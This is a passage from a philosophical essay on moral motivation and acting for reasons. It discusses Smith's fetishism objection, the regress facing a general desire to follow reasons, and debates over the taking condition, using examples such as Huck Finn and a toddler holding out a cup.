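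The desire that moves an agent to act might be of either of two kinds. An employer who wants to hire the best candidate, whoever that turns out to be, has what philosophers call a desire *de dicto* to hire the best candidate, because the idea of being the best is part of what she wants. An employer who wants to hire Maria, who is in fact the best, has that desire only *de re*. She wants to hire the person who fits the description, but the description isn't part of what she wants. Similarly, one voter may want to do what is right, whatever that is, while another may want the poor to have decent housing, which he also happens to think is right.

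Smith argues that externalists need the *de dicto* desire to do whatever is right. The voter's old concerns favoured the libertarians, so they can't explain his new motivation, but this desire would redirect him as soon as he changed his mind. But Smith thinks good people care directly about honesty, justice and the welfare of their friends and children. He says that someone whose only basic moral concern was to do the right thing would have "a fetish or moral vice". Smith cites Bernard Williams's example of a man who sees his wife drowning and is moved by the thought that she is his wife and that it is permissible to save her. Williams remarked that this man has had one thought too many. According to Smith, internalists can avoid the problem by saying that the voter's new judgement produces a direct concern for the new values.

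Strandberg (2007), in *Externalism and the Content of Moral Motivation*, replies that externalists can explain many changes of motivation without the *de dicto* desire. Suppose a woman thinks it right to help people in need and wants to help them. She gives nothing to beggars because she expects them to spend the money on drugs. When she learns that they won't, she judges that giving is right, and her existing desire to help people in need motivates her to give.

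This doesn't cover Smith's voter, who has changed his mind about what makes things right. Strandberg suggests that such people often already have desires that fit their new view. A person who gives up egoism and starts helping others, for example, probably had some unselfish inclinations before. But a prior desire seems to explain too little. The voter may always have cared somewhat about equality, but if he cared more about low taxes, we still need to know why equality now motivates him more. Smith claimed that motivation reliably follows judgement. It would be surprising if people happened to have desires of the right strength for each moral view they might come to hold, and Strandberg grants that they may not always have a fitting desire.

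James Dreier's *Dispositions and Fetishes* (2000) fills this gap with a second-order desire. Suppose the voter wants to desire whatever is right. Once he is convinced about equality, this leads him to desire equality, and he may then want it for its own sake. Similarly, a stepfather can begin by thinking that he ought to love his wife's son and end up loving the boy, and it would be odd to accuse him of loving only his duty. But second-order desires often work slowly, as when someone wants to want to exercise, so the voter may not desire equality in time for the election. Zhang also objects that this second-order desire is part of being rational and so unavailable to externalists, which would be a further difficulty.

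Svavarsdóttir responds more boldly that there is nothing wrong with wanting to do what is right under that description, and points out that the desire need not be in the foreground of a person's thoughts. Strandberg agrees, and adds that a person with this desire still cares about features of an act other than its rightness. Such a person might think an act right because it relieves someone's pain, for example. If she learns that it doesn't, she may well conclude that it isn't right, and will then lose her motivation to do it.

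Strandberg also distinguishes two people whom Smith might have in mind. The first reliably detects the features that make acts right and cares about them. She never undergoes a conversion like the voter's, because she was never fundamentally mistaken. The second does whatever he judges right, though he may be badly wrong about it, and there is no reason to expect his motives to be ideal. This division is a little too neat, because many decent people do change some of their basic moral views, but it shows a real tension in Smith's case. His example requires someone who is good enough for the *de dicto* motive to look out of place but mistaken enough to need it.

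Smith's charge is strongest if the desire to do right is a person's *only* basic moral concern, but externalists don't have to say that it is. A nurse at the end of a double shift may have no sympathy left for a rude patient and still bring him water because she thinks she ought to. On other days she brings it because he is thirsty. Few people would call her a fetishist for having a second motive to fall back on. Smith's own positive account may also be flawed. Strandberg mentions an argument by Alexander Miller that it fails to give good people the direct concerns Smith says they have.

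Someone could make the same complaint about the broader general desire: if Ronnie helps Katie because he wants to follow reasons, she seems to be just an occasion for following them. Velleman has a good answer. He compares the aim of making sense to the aim of efficiency, which nobody can pursue without some other aim. Someone who shops efficiently is still shopping for the sake of the food, and efficiency governs only how she does it. Ronnie can likewise help Katie for her own sake while also aiming to do something that makes sense. This answer fits an aim that regulates other motives, but it works much less well if the desire to follow reasons is supposed to be the source of Ronnie's motive to help her.

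### What makes the general desire effective

In Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but not yet that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to accept a further premise, that if the first two are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise accepts it but still doesn't draw the conclusion. Achilles then adds that if all three premises are true, the conclusion must be true, and months later he is still adding premises. The usual lesson is that reasoning requires more than accepting premises. A reasoner must also be disposed to move from premises to conclusion, and she can't acquire that disposition just by accepting another premise.

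Dreier gave a practical version in *Humean Doubts about the Practical Justification of Morality* (1997). It concerns what he calls the means/ends rule (quoted in Jollimore 2005, *Why Is Instrumental Rationality Rational*). Under this rule, if you desire to do one thing and believe that you will do it by doing another, you ought to do the other. Imagine a woman who wants to catch the last train and believes that she will catch it by leaving now, but feels no pull towards leaving. Like Korsgaard's patient, she wouldn't be helped by a further desire, such as a desire to follow the rule, because leaving now would only be a means to satisfying that desire too. Dreier concludes that the rule has a special status, because no reason could move someone who wasn't guided by it.

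The general-desire view faces a regress of the same form. Take Cassidy again:

1. Cassidy recognises that her promise is a reason to go to dinner.
2. According to the view, this doesn't move her unless she also desires to do what there is reason to do.
3. That desire doesn't mention dinner. For it to send her there, she must be aware that going to dinner would be a case of doing what there is reason to do.
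4. Something must make this new awareness effective. If awareness is never effective without a further desire that makes it so, she needs another desire, to do whatever would satisfy her desire to do what there is reason to do.
5. She must then be aware that going to dinner would satisfy this second desire. That awareness needs a third desire, and so on without end.
6. Since people do go to dinner, some combination of states must move them without a further desire to make it effective.

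Defenders of the sufficiency view will ask why recognising the promise as a reason couldn't have moved Cassidy at the start, without the general desire. The regress defeats one argument for the general desire, that awareness of a reason always needs a desire to make it effective.

It doesn't defeat the view itself, because a Humean can stop at the third step. Cassidy has a desire to do what there is reason to do and a belief that going to dinner would satisfy it. If Finlay is right that desiring an end includes some motivation towards the means, she needs no second desire. Stopping here isn't arbitrary, because Cassidy now has a desire as well as a belief, which she didn't have when she merely recognised the promise.

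Dreier's argument even gives the Humean some support. If the woman at the station isn't moved by means, giving her another desire won't help. But if Cassidy responds to means normally and is unmoved by her promise, giving her a desire to do what there is reason to do would help. So everyone has to accept that a desire and a belief about means can move people without further help, but only defenders of the sufficiency view have to accept that recognising a reason can do so too. The Humean view is therefore more economical, but this argument for it is only as strong as the evidence that people have the general desire.

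### Whether a disposition to follow reasons is a desire

We may be able to stop the regress more quickly. The Tortoise lacks a disposition to draw conclusions, and we could say that the general desire is likewise just a disposition to be moved by the reasons one recognises. Cassidy then doesn't need to notice that going to dinner would satisfy the desire. She recognises the reason, and the disposition leads her to go.

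But defenders of the sufficiency view already believe in this disposition, which is a large part of what makes someone an agent of the right kind. Nobody thinks that a person must *want* to be logical to follow a proof. If "desire" adds nothing to "disposition", the two views are the same. Velleman reads Korsgaard, a leading defender of the sufficiency view, as accepting something very like a general desire. He thinks she allows that considerations move people only with the help of some motive, and that she merely claims this motive may belong to their rationality rather than their ends.

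Smith's definition of desire doesn't distinguish the views. A disposition to follow reasons tends to persist when a person notices that she isn't following them, and it moves her to start, so it counts as a desire by his definition. Sinhababu's fuller account is more useful because it predicts effects besides action. Someone who wanted to do what there is reason to do should feel uneasy when she thinks she is ignoring a good reason, and pleased or relieved when she acts on one. Many people feel this way about obligations, but it is much less obvious that they feel it about reasons as such. A woman who takes an umbrella because it looks like rain may be glad to stay dry, but she is unlikely to be glad that she has responded to a reason.

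Clark's frying pan suggests another test. A person who wants there to be things that she finds will look for something to find. Similarly, someone who wanted to act on reasons might look for reasons to act on when she had none. Some people can't bear an empty afternoon and look for something worth doing. Others are content to sit in the garden until something comes up, and then respond to it perfectly well. They seem to have the disposition to respond to reasons without any desire for reasons to respond to, though a general-desire theorist could say that they are averse to going against reasons, and that sitting in the garden doesn't go against any.

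A single desire should also have a single strength. If it weakened, a person's response to every kind of recognised reason should weaken with it. Severe depression sometimes looks like this, but the man who saves carefully for his retirement and ignores his neighbours doesn't fit the pattern. If he recognises both his future needs and his neighbours' needs as reasons of some weight, his general desire ought to motivate him to act on both. A defender of the view must say either that he doesn't really see his neighbours' needs as reasons, which is also what Scanlon would say, or that most of his motivation comes from specific desires concerning himself. The second answer is plausible, but it means that the general desire explains less of what ordinary people do than the view implied.

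### Acting against one's own judgement

People sometimes do what they believe they have more reason not to do. A man trying to give up smoking judges that the reasons are clearly against another cigarette, but he lights one anyway. This is easy to explain if he has an ordinary desire to do what the reasons favour, because that desire might have a force of 5 and his craving a force of 8.

The man is harder to understand if action has a constitutive aim. If part of the aim of any action were to do what the reasons favour, he would be going against something that supposedly makes him an agent at all. Some addicts may not really be acting, because the craving has taken over, as the resentment did in Velleman's quarrel. But that is hard to believe of a man who finds his lighter, steps outside so as not to wake the baby, and remarks that he shouldn't be doing this.

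Another worry concerns aims that nobody can go against. *Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* discusses the Humean theory of rationality by comparison with the king in Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince*, who commands only what is going to happen anyway. No one disobeys him, but he exercises no authority. The comparison applies equally to an aim that every action automatically achieves. Such an aim couldn't guide the smoker, because he could never fall short of it.

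Velleman sees part of this problem. He rejects the ancient idea that every action aims at something the agent thinks good, because he believes that people can perversely pursue ends they think bad. The aims he himself assigns to action seem to allow this. The smoker knows that he is about to light a cigarette, does so under conscious control, and can make sense of his action because he knows about his craving. *Agency and Normative Self-Governance* also doubts that people reasoning about what to do must take their conclusions to be justified. If they needn't, an agent can direct his own behaviour without supposing that the reasons support it.

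However, on Velleman's theory, a reason for an action is whatever indicates that the action would make sense. If lighting up makes the most sense for a man with this craving and this history, he has most reason to light up, and he is wrong to think otherwise. That is a strange thing to tell someone who is trying to stop. Velleman might answer that refusing would make more sense given everything the man cares about. But then, by lighting up, the smoker is again acting against the aim that makes him an agent.

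An aim can be part of an activity without controlling every move. A chess player who is furious with her opponent may make a move she knows is weak, but she is still playing and still aims to win. In the same way, the smoker can have the aim of following reasons and fail to live up to it. This would explain why he feels uneasy as he reaches for the lighter, but not why he smokes tonight when he resisted last night. To explain that, we have to know how strong the aim was compared with the craving on each night, just as we would if the aim were an ordinary desire.

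## Whether the agent must see the fact as a reason

The general-desire view and Scanlon's version of the sufficiency view both require people to recognise facts as reasons. If the traveller ran for a reason without recognising it as one, neither view explains why he ran.

According to the taking condition, an agent who responds for a reason must take the consideration to be a normative reason for that response. If this condition holds, a traveller who ran for the reason that he had fifteen minutes left must have taken this to count in favour of running. He need not have thought that running was the best option, or even a sensible one.

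Some philosophers make it true by definition that the agent must see the fact as a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes motivating reasons as those that the agent takes to favour and justify her action. On that definition, nobody could have a motivating reason without seeing it that way, and the dispute would be about whether the traveller had a motivating reason at all. If a motivating reason is just whatever the agent acts in light of, one can still ask whether acting in light of something involves taking it to be a reason. In *Motivierende Gründe*, a survey in German, Jean Moritz Müller says that what an agent must grasp to have a motivating reason is among the most discussed questions in the field.

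### Why philosophers accept the condition

In *Acting and Believing Under the Guise of Normative Reasons*, Singh defends the condition by considering what makes an action intelligible. On this account, an agent acts for a reason when she represents a consideration as counting in favour of the action and this representation explains the action in the right way. Jordy knows that volunteering at a charity would help others, and he thinks this counts in favour of doing it. But he volunteers only because it will impress someone he is interested in. He represents both facts as reasons, but only the second makes his action intelligible.

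The standard for making sense is low. Singh allows that a man might believe the moon is made of cheese because of who is president. The belief would be absurd, but once we know that he takes one thing to support the other, we can at least criticise his reasoning as bad. Quinn's radio man doesn't meet even this standard, because he sees nothing in favour of turning radios on.

This is a good argument that an agent must see something in what she does, but it is less clear that she must have a thought about reasons. When a child hears an ice-cream van and runs outside, we understand her by thinking about ice cream, without asking what she takes to count in favour of running. Singh could reply that finding ice cream attractive is already a way of seeing a reason to get some, but then the condition requires much less than it seemed to.

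Other philosophers accept the condition because it distinguishes acting for a reason from merely being caused to act. Matthew Silverstein, in *Agency and Normative Self-Governance*, imagines having an extreme fear of fire and sprinting for the nearest exit when the alarm goes off. The alarm is a good reason to leave, and it causes the sprint. But someone in this state panics without registering that the alarm counts in favour of leaving, and Silverstein concludes that he doesn't act for that reason. The general argument has two premises:

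1. To act for a reason, an agent must respond to a consideration *as* a reason. She must respond to its power to justify the action or, if it is a bad reason, to the power it seems to have.
2. She can do this only by taking the consideration to be a reason.

Silverstein accepts the first premise but looks for a way to reject the second. The case allows this because the panicking man differs from a calm colleague in other ways too. If someone shouted that it was only a drill, the colleague would sit down again, but the panicking man would keep running.

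Paul Boghossian makes a similar claim about inference. McHugh and Way (2016) describe and reject it in *Against the Taking Condition*. A woman thinks her keys are either in her bag or in her jacket, and that they aren't in her jacket, so she concludes they are in her bag. Her first two beliefs might also produce the third through some quirk of the brain, without her doing anything. According to Boghossian, she is inferring only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion and draws it because of that.

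Korsgaard connects the condition with self-consciousness. Because human beings are aware of what inclines them to act, they can step back from an inclination and ask whether it gives them a reason. She writes that we "constitute ourselves as agents" by choosing our actions in accordance with principles of practical reason. On this view, when the frightened man bolts, his fear drives him out of the building. If he considers the alarm, decides that it is a reason to leave and leaves, the action is his own. But people usually act without stopping to reflect. Korsgaard can reply that they could have reflected. That ability may be enough to make an action theirs, but it doesn't mean that they took the fact to be a reason.

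### Toddlers, habits and Huck Finn

A two-year-old notices that her cup is empty and holds it out to her father. It seems natural to say that she did this because the cup was empty, in the same sense of "because" as when an adult does it. But she probably has no idea of one thing's counting in favour of another. This is the over-intellectualisation objection, and it runs as follows:

1. Small children and some animals act for reasons.
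2. They lack the concept of a reason.
3. Nobody can take a fact to be a reason without having that concept.
4. So an agent can act for a reason without taking it to be one.

Kurt Sylvan's *What Apparent Reasons Appear To Be* (2015) quotes a version of the objection from Derek Parfit, who adds that even some rational adults seem to lack the concept. Many philosophers who tie agency to reasons reject the first premise for animals. They think a dog can act, but only human beings act for reasons. This is harder to believe about the two-year-old, who will ask for milk in words within months and doesn't seem to be doing anything fundamentally different now.

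Habits are less of a problem for the condition than they seem. A woman locks her front door every morning while thinking about work. She has the concept of a reason, and a defender of the condition can say that she believes locking the door keeps burglars out and that this is a reason to lock it, just as she believes that Paris is in France when she isn't thinking about it. But having the belief isn't enough, because, as McHugh and Way point out, the taking condition requires that the taking help to explain the response. She would mention burglars if asked, but that doesn't show that a belief about reasons helped to explain why she turned the key this morning.

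Some angry acts are done for reasons, but others may not be. A man who shouts at his brother for lying to him is responding to the lie, and he probably thinks, at least while shouting, that his brother deserves it. Rosalind Hursthouse's *Arational Actions* (1991) describes a woman who, in a wave of hatred, tears at a photograph of her enemy and gouges out the eyes. She does this intentionally, but she need not think that anything counts in favour of it. Hursthouse concluded that people do some things intentionally without doing them for a reason. If she is right, the case doesn't threaten the taking condition, which covers only what people do for reasons. But it does limit what we can learn about motivation from the condition, because anger moved the woman even though she need not have seen any reason to act.

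Huckleberry Finn is a harder case. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim is stealing from Jim's owner, and he sets off in a canoe to turn him in. As he leaves, Jim calls after him that Huck is the only friend he has. When two armed men ask whether the man on the raft is black or white, Huck can't bring himself to tell the truth and says the man is white. He then blames himself for being too weak to do right. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly thinks Huck acts for good moral reasons without knowing it. Over weeks of talking to Jim, Huck has come to see him as a person like himself, and this moves him even though he would deny that it justifies anything.

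But someone can believe that an action is wrong and still see something in its favour. Singh makes this point about what Arpaly calls "inverse akrasia", in which someone does the right thing against his own mistaken judgement. Huck may have seen Jim's friendship as a reason to protect him, but judged that the duty to return stolen property outweighed it. He would be a counterexample to the taking condition only if he saw nothing in favour of what he did, and Twain's Huck, who keeps remembering how Jim thanked him, seems to have seen something. The case does refute a stronger requirement, that people who act for a reason must judge their action right or best. It is also a problem for the general-desire view, because a desire to do what the reasons favour, together with Huck's beliefs, would have pushed him to give Jim up, so something else must have moved him.

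The over-intellectualisation objection also counts most heavily against the general-desire view. A toddler without the concept of a reason can't want to do what there is reason to do, or see holding out her cup as a way of doing it. The objection also counts against Scanlon's explanation of action by judgements about reasons, and against Gregory's identification of desires with beliefs about reasons, which is why Gregory had to suggest that cats might have drives but no desires. The specific-desire view avoids the objection, since the toddler needs only to want milk and to believe that holding out the cup will get her some. Defenders of the sufficiency view can also avoid it if they think that awareness of the situation itself can move people, though they may require other sophisticated thoughts. Nagel's thought that one is a single person among others, all equally real, is also beyond a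 toddler. Velleman's aim of making sense to oneself doesn't involve the concept of a reason, but two-year-olds show little sign of trying to understand themselves.

### Taking as a belief or an appearance

A defender of the condition can insist that toddlers do have the concept. Having a concept doesn't require being able to put it into words, and perhaps having the concept of a reason consists only in treating facts in the ways that would suit reasons. Sylvan thinks someone could defend this view, but that it has a drawback. A cat may treat its owners like vending machines, but few people would conclude that it has the concept of a vending machine or that its owners seem to it to be vending machines.

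Sylvan therefore distinguishes two versions of the objection to the view that a fact gives someone an apparent reason only if it seems to her to be a reason. On the strong version, the view is false because rational creatures can lack the concept of a reason. On the modest version, the view avoids making rationality too intellectual only if some controversial theory about concepts is correct, so a theory that doesn't depend on this would be better. Sylvan accepts only the modest version, which seems fair, since we know so little about how two-year-olds think. The modest version gives us grounds to reject the view only if someone can offer a theory that doesn't depend on such controversial claims about concepts.

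Replacing the concept of a reason with a simpler one helps only to a limited extent. Toddlers may be able to think of things as nice or scary before they can think of reasons. Sylvan replies that reasons can also favour beliefs. Suppose a small girl knows that the dog is in the kitchen or the garden, sees that it isn't in the kitchen, and concludes that it is in the garden. If she had to see what she knows as favouring her belief, she would need to think about her own believing. Children can probably make such inferences well before they can do that. The reply is weaker for actions, since a child who can think about running and about ice cream may be able to think of running as a nice thing to do.

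Singh tries to make the condition easier to meet by weakening the attitude it requires. On Singh's account, an agent can represent a consideration as a reason without believing that it is one. She only has to apply the concept of counting in favour, and she need not apply it under any particular description. This helps with people who act against their beliefs about reasons. Suppose Luke goes downstairs again to check that his front door is locked, because he might have forgotten to lock it the last time he checked. He believes that this tiny chance is no reason to go. Singh says that either Luke still represents the chance on some level as a reason, or a compulsion is pushing him and he doesn't act for a reason at all.

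Each description probably fits some people who check their doors. If Luke stops when told that his daughter has just locked the door, that is some sign that the chance still looks like a reason to him, whereas a compulsion might make him go down anyway. Without such evidence, the phrase "on some level" makes it impossible to give a counterexample to the condition. Whenever someone seems to act on a consideration he doesn't regard as a reason, Singh can say that it did look like a reason to him or that he didn't act on it.

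The weaker attitude does little to answer the objection about the toddler. McHugh and Way observe that if taking is an appearance with conceptual content, it requires the same concepts as a belief would. Singh replies to worries about children and animals that if they really are agents who act for reasons, "then of course they have this concept". This assumes that acting for reasons requires the concept, which is what the objection disputes. A defender would do better to find a kind of representation that needs no concepts. Perhaps the cup looks to the toddler like something to hold out, much as a chair looks like something to sit on. She would then represent an action as called for without thinking about reasons, although it isn't clear that this would amount to taking the empty cup to be a reason.

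### Sylvan on apparent reasons

Sylvan's own theory is about rationality. If someone has put arsenic in the lemonade, a guest has a conclusive reason not to drink it, but she isn't irrational to drink it if she has no way of knowing about the arsenic. Many philosophers conclude that being rational involves responding to apparent reasons, not to all the reasons there are, and Sylvan asks what makes something an apparent reason. This question differs slightly from what it is to act for a reason, because people can ignore apparent reasons. But both answers depend on whether the agent must see the fact as a reason or only has to see the fact.

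On what Sylvan calls the *de dicto* view, a consideration is an apparent reason for someone to do something when it appears to her to be an objective reason to do it. He declines to rely on this view because of its burdens. On the *de re* view, the consideration must appear to her to be true, and it must be something that would be an objective reason if it were true. The toddler easily meets both conditions, because her cup appears to her to be empty and an empty cup is a reason to ask for more.

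Sylvan argues that the *de re* view counts too many things as apparent reasons. Suppose Jones knows a proposition that entails another, but only the greatest logicians could see the entailment. The first proposition is an objective reason to believe the second, and it is apparent to Jones. So on the *de re* view he has an apparent reason to believe the second, even though he is in no position to treat the first as supporting it. Sylvan finds it implausible that rationality could require people to respond to considerations they can't rationally treat as reasons.

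Requiring the entailment to be apparent to Jones as well would avoid this result, but it would create new problems. People often follow rules of inference correctly without having any beliefs about them, so the requirement would wrongly imply that they lack some apparent reasons. It also overlooks differences in skill. A new doctor and an experienced one can know the same facts about a patient, yet only the experienced one may be able to treat a slight fever as a reason to operate. The new doctor may lack an ability rather than information.

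The *de re* view also leaves out some apparent reasons. In one of Sylvan's examples, a run of illusions makes it seem to scientists that things of one kind always have a certain property, when the laws of nature guarantee that they never do. The scientists then learn that a new object is of that kind. It would be rational for them to treat this as a reason to believe that the object has the property. In fact it is a conclusive reason to believe the opposite, so on the *de re* view it can't even be an apparent reason for the belief they form.

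Sylvan's alternative keeps the link to being seen as a reason, but replaces representing with treating. To treat something like a reason is to be disposed to respond to it in all or most of the ways that would be right if it were one. A consideration is then an apparent reason for someone to do something if and only if:

1. it appears to her to be the case;
2. she is attracted to treating it like an objective reason to do that thing;
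3. this attraction manifests a competence to treat considerations of that sort like objective reasons only if they are objective reasons.

Being attracted here means feeling some pull. Sylvan doesn't require the agent actually to treat the consideration like a reason, because a weak-willed person can have a conclusive apparent reason and fail to act on it. The theory deals with the scientists by allowing the competence to misfire. They remain good at learning from experience when illusions mislead them, just as a good archer remains good when a gust spoils her shot. But someone who has the competence must also be using it. Julia generally reasons well from evidence but is biased about one topic, where her bias happens to lead her to a conclusion that the evidence supports. She has no apparent reason for that conclusion, because her attraction comes from the bias.

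A competence also has to be reasonably general. Sylvan imagines a man who concludes that Bob is taller than Mary on learning that Bob is six feet tall and Mary is five, but who draws no other correct conclusions about height. He hasn't grasped why the one fact supports the other. Sylvan therefore adds that where good patterns of reasoning connect a consideration with a response, the agent must be competent with at least one of those patterns.

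The theory gives a plausible account of the toddler, who has a fairly general ability to respond to empty cups and needs no concept of a reason. It does less to solve the motivation problem. Having an apparent reason already includes feeling a pull, so it can't explain why someone felt the pull. Her competence has to explain that. This puts Sylvan near the sufficiency view, with competence making someone the right kind of agent. But a Humean could say that the pull is just a desire, and Sinhababu would agree if the toddler keeps looking towards the fridge before the milk arrives and is delighted when it does.

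### Treating a fact as a reason

Lord and Sylvan, in *Prime Time (for the Basing Relation)*, apply the idea of treating something as a reason to motivating reasons for belief. Sam believes that Billy is kind because Billy gives to Oxfam. On their account, Billy's giving is Sam's motivating reason because Sam holds the belief in virtue of treating the giving as a normative reason for it. They explain "in virtue of" by Sam's further disposition to revise the belief if he stops treating the giving as a reason. If he began to suspect that Billy gives only for his reputation, he would probably reconsider whether Billy is kind.

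Markus Schlosser took a similar approach to action in *Taking Something as a Reason for Action* (2012). He wanted a middle position between the view that a desire and a belief are enough for acting for a reason and the view that acting for a reason requires deliberation. He argued that people who act for reasons take things as reasons but need not consciously think about reasons. His account fits the example of the woman locking her door.

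Lord and Sylvan discuss a case in which a brain lesion disposes a woman to form a second belief whenever she forms a first. She may respond like someone who treats the first belief as a reason for the second, but she isn't reasoning. They could exclude this case by saying that treating something as a reason involves being disposed to *reason* from it. But this would be circular, because they want to explain reasoning in terms of treating something as a reason.

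Lord and Sylvan appeal instead to competence, which they think can't be analysed further within the theory of knowledge. Since people can treat bad reasons as reasons, this competence can't always be competence at reasoning well. They answer that every rule of reasoning, even a bad one, sets a standard. Someone who regularly reasons "if it rained, the street is wet; the street is wet; so it rained" is following an invalid rule, but she can follow it skilfully. On their view, to treat a fact as a reason is to have a competence relative to some rule of reasoning, good or bad. The woman with the lesion isn't following any rule, so she has no such competence and doesn't count as treating the fact as a reason. But this raises the question of what it is to follow a rule rather than merely behave in accordance with one, and that question is at least as hard as the one about reasons.

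The distinction between good and bad rules also explains how people can have good reasons and use them badly. Sam knows that Terry's car is in the driveway, which is good evidence that Terry took the bus to work. Sam reasons that the car would be there if Terry had taken the bus, and that since it is there, Terry took the bus. He would reason the same way on a Wednesday, when Terry shares a lift to work and the car's presence is not evidence that Terry took the bus. Lord and Sylvan conclude that Sam has a motivating reason that happens to match a good one, but that he doesn't believe *for* a good reason. To do that, he would need a competence to revise his belief if the car stopped being good evidence.

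Müller argued in 2023 that explaining action for a reason in terms of dispositions distorts the relation between people and the reasons for which they act. He thinks of acting for a reason as responding to it, in a sense close to answering a question. When a woman breaks off lunch because a colleague has made a snide remark, the remark calls for a response, or seems to her to, and she responds by leaving. On his view, nobody responds to a reason in this sense by accident. Dispositions, even skilled ones, can ensure that her behaviour fits the remark, but they leave out her awareness of responding to it. A skilled photographer might reliably take beautiful pictures while believing that they were ugly, but Müller thinks that agents can't be so detached from their own reasons.

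He therefore prefers to keep the original condition and make it easier for simple creatures to satisfy. An agent might represent a consideration as a reason implicitly, in a state that is about reasons, even if she couldn't form the corresponding belief. A toddler could be in such a state, and so could Huck Finn, even though he explicitly believes the opposite.

Müller is right that responding to a remark involves more than producing suitable behaviour. But the comparison with questions helps less with the traveller, since it seems strained to say that the time on his watch called on him to run and that he was aware of answering it. It is also hard to say what would show that a toddler has an implicit representation of a reason as well as a disposition to respond like someone who has one. Surprise or correction might be evidence. If she holds out the cup, notices that it still has milk in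 it and takes it back with a puzzled look, she seems to register that something was wrong with what she did. But an account in terms of treating would also predict this, since responding in the right ways includes stopping once the cup turns out not to be empty.

McHugh and Way wouldn't count treating as a version of the taking condition. They think it plausible that people who infer treat their premises as supporting their conclusions, but they deny that this has the important consequences Boghossian draws from the condition. The same is true of motivation. If treating the dancing as a reason just means being disposed to go because of it, then saying that Ronnie treated it as a reason doesn't explain why he went, or at least explains only that his going wasn't a fluke.

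### Doing without the condition

Besides the objection about concepts, McHugh and Way raise two difficulties for the view that inferring involves believing that one's premises support one's conclusion. The first is how this belief could be rational. A detective who infers from fingerprints that the butler did it would need a rational belief that these fingerprints support this conclusion. She would ordinarily infer that belief from some general principle about fingerprints and weapons, but then she would need a further rational belief that the principle supports it, and so on. The second difficulty is what the belief does. It can't be another premise, because that would start Carroll's regress. If it helps her apply a rule instead, we still need to explain how. If taking one's premises to support one's conclusion is an appearance and not a belief, the regress about rationality may stop, since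 appearances don't obviously need support, but the difficulty about its role remains.

The best reason to accept the condition may be that openly violating it is strange. It would be odd for a man to infer from his horoscope that he will pass his test and then add that his horoscope doesn't support this conclusion. If inferring involved taking the premises to support the conclusion, he would be contradicting himself, which would explain the oddity. McHugh and Way think a weaker claim explains it just as well. Perhaps it is impossible, or just very irrational, to infer something while judging that the premises *don't* support it. Neither explanation requires people who infer to have a view about support.

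They support this by comparing action with belief. It would be equally strange to believe something while believing that there is no reason to believe it. But not every belief can involve a further belief that there is reason for it, because that further belief would need another, without end. So this kind of oddity doesn't always come from a hidden judgement about reasons. The argument seems to me to succeed for belief. Action creates no such regress, since acting doesn't consist in believing, so defenders of the guise of reasons in action can resist the comparison. They then need another argument that a person who acts must have a view about what favours her action.

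Kieran Setiya denies that an agent must see a fact as a reason in order to act on it. In his example, a man is running out of a burning house in his underwear. Someone points out that his family is still inside, so the fire is a reason to go upstairs and rescue them, not to save himself. The man agrees that the danger is no reason for him to run, but says it is the reason for which he is running. On Setiya's view, to know one's reason in this sense is to know what explains one's action, and people can know this without thinking that anything justifies the action.

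The man's words are coherent, but it isn't clear that they are true of him. A threat to his life surely counts for something against staying, even if saving his family matters far more. It would be natural for him to see it that way while he runs, and to call the danger "no reason" because he thinks it is no excuse. Singh would say that he still represents the danger as a reason, which is easy to believe in this case. A better example for Setiya would be someone calm who acts on a consideration that doesn't attract him at all, but such people are hard to find.

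Silverstein objects to Setiya on different grounds. If acting for reasons and responding to justifications are separate capacities, it is puzzling that they always seem to occur together. Silverstein claims that every creature we know of that acts for reasons can sensibly be criticised for acting for bad ones. Setiya can explain why responding to justifications requires acting for reasons, since nobody can stop herself from acting for bad reasons unless she knows what her reasons are. But this does not explain why anyone who acts for reasons can also respond to justifications.

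However, whether the capacities always occur together depends on whom we count as an agent. If a dog runs to the kitchen because it hears a tin being opened, it seems to act for a reason, but it would be silly to tell the dog that this was a bad reason. Anyone who accepts the first premise of the over-intellectualisation objection therefore has an example of one capacity without the other. Silverstein can reply that the dog isn't an agent in the full sense, but Setiya's critics can't accept that reply and also use the dog against the taking condition.

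Silverstein also doubts the guise of reasons, partly because people can go on deliberating after they have decided what they have most reason to do. A student may know that she has most reason to start her essay and still wonder whether to start it. Her remaining deliberation must then be about something other than her reasons. This is a good objection to the view that deciding what to do is the same as deciding what one has most reason to do. It does not count against the taking condition, because if she goes to the cinema instead, she can still see the film as some reason to go.

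Silverstein's preferred solution is that people can respond to a reason's power to justify without judging it to be a reason. He argues that this requires a reductive account of reasons, one that explains what it is to be a reason in other terms. Suppose, for example, that being a reason consists in showing that an action would serve the agent's ends. Someone who notices that leaving now would get her to the station on time, and leaves because of that, would be responding to what makes the fact a reason. She wouldn't need the concept of a reason to do this, any more than a thirsty person needs the concept of H₂O to look for water.

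Lord and Sylvan don't reduce reasons to anything else, and suggest that a reduction may not be necessary. People can be disposed to form beliefs only where one thing really does entail another, even though entailment is abstract and has no causal power. Lord and Sylvan think sensitivity to whether something is a good reason is no more mysterious. But this covers only good reasons. Nothing justified Othello in killing Desdemona, so he can't have been sensitive to a real justification, and they would have to say that he treated her supposed betrayal as a reason by following a bad rule. On a reductive account like the one about ends, Othello thinks that killing her will serve his end of revenge, and responds to that. This explains his case more easily, but relies on something he already wanted.

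## Whether one account can cover action, belief and emotion

Othello's wish for revenge may help explain why he kills Desdemona, but it doesn't explain why he believes she has betrayed him. He believes it because of what Iago tells him and because her handkerchief turns up in another man's hands, even though he wants it to be false.

Ordinary beliefs raise the same difficulty for the specific-desire view. Sylvan's *Epistemic Reasons II* mentions John, who believes that it rained because the streets are wet. John need not have wanted rain, or anything that rain would help or hinder. If he had left his washing out and was hoping for a dry night, he would draw the same conclusion. This suggests an objection:

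1. Awareness of the wet streets leads John to believe that it rained, and no desire of his explains the belief.
2. Forming a belief for a reason and forming an intention for a reason are the same kind of response.
3. So awareness of a fact should also be able to lead someone to form an intention without a desire.

Humeans can reply that they never set out to explain belief. Davidson's pair of a desire and a belief was meant to explain actions, and the Humean theory is usually a theory of action too. That is fair, but critics will still want to know why people need a desire to act but not to believe.

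### One election, several responses

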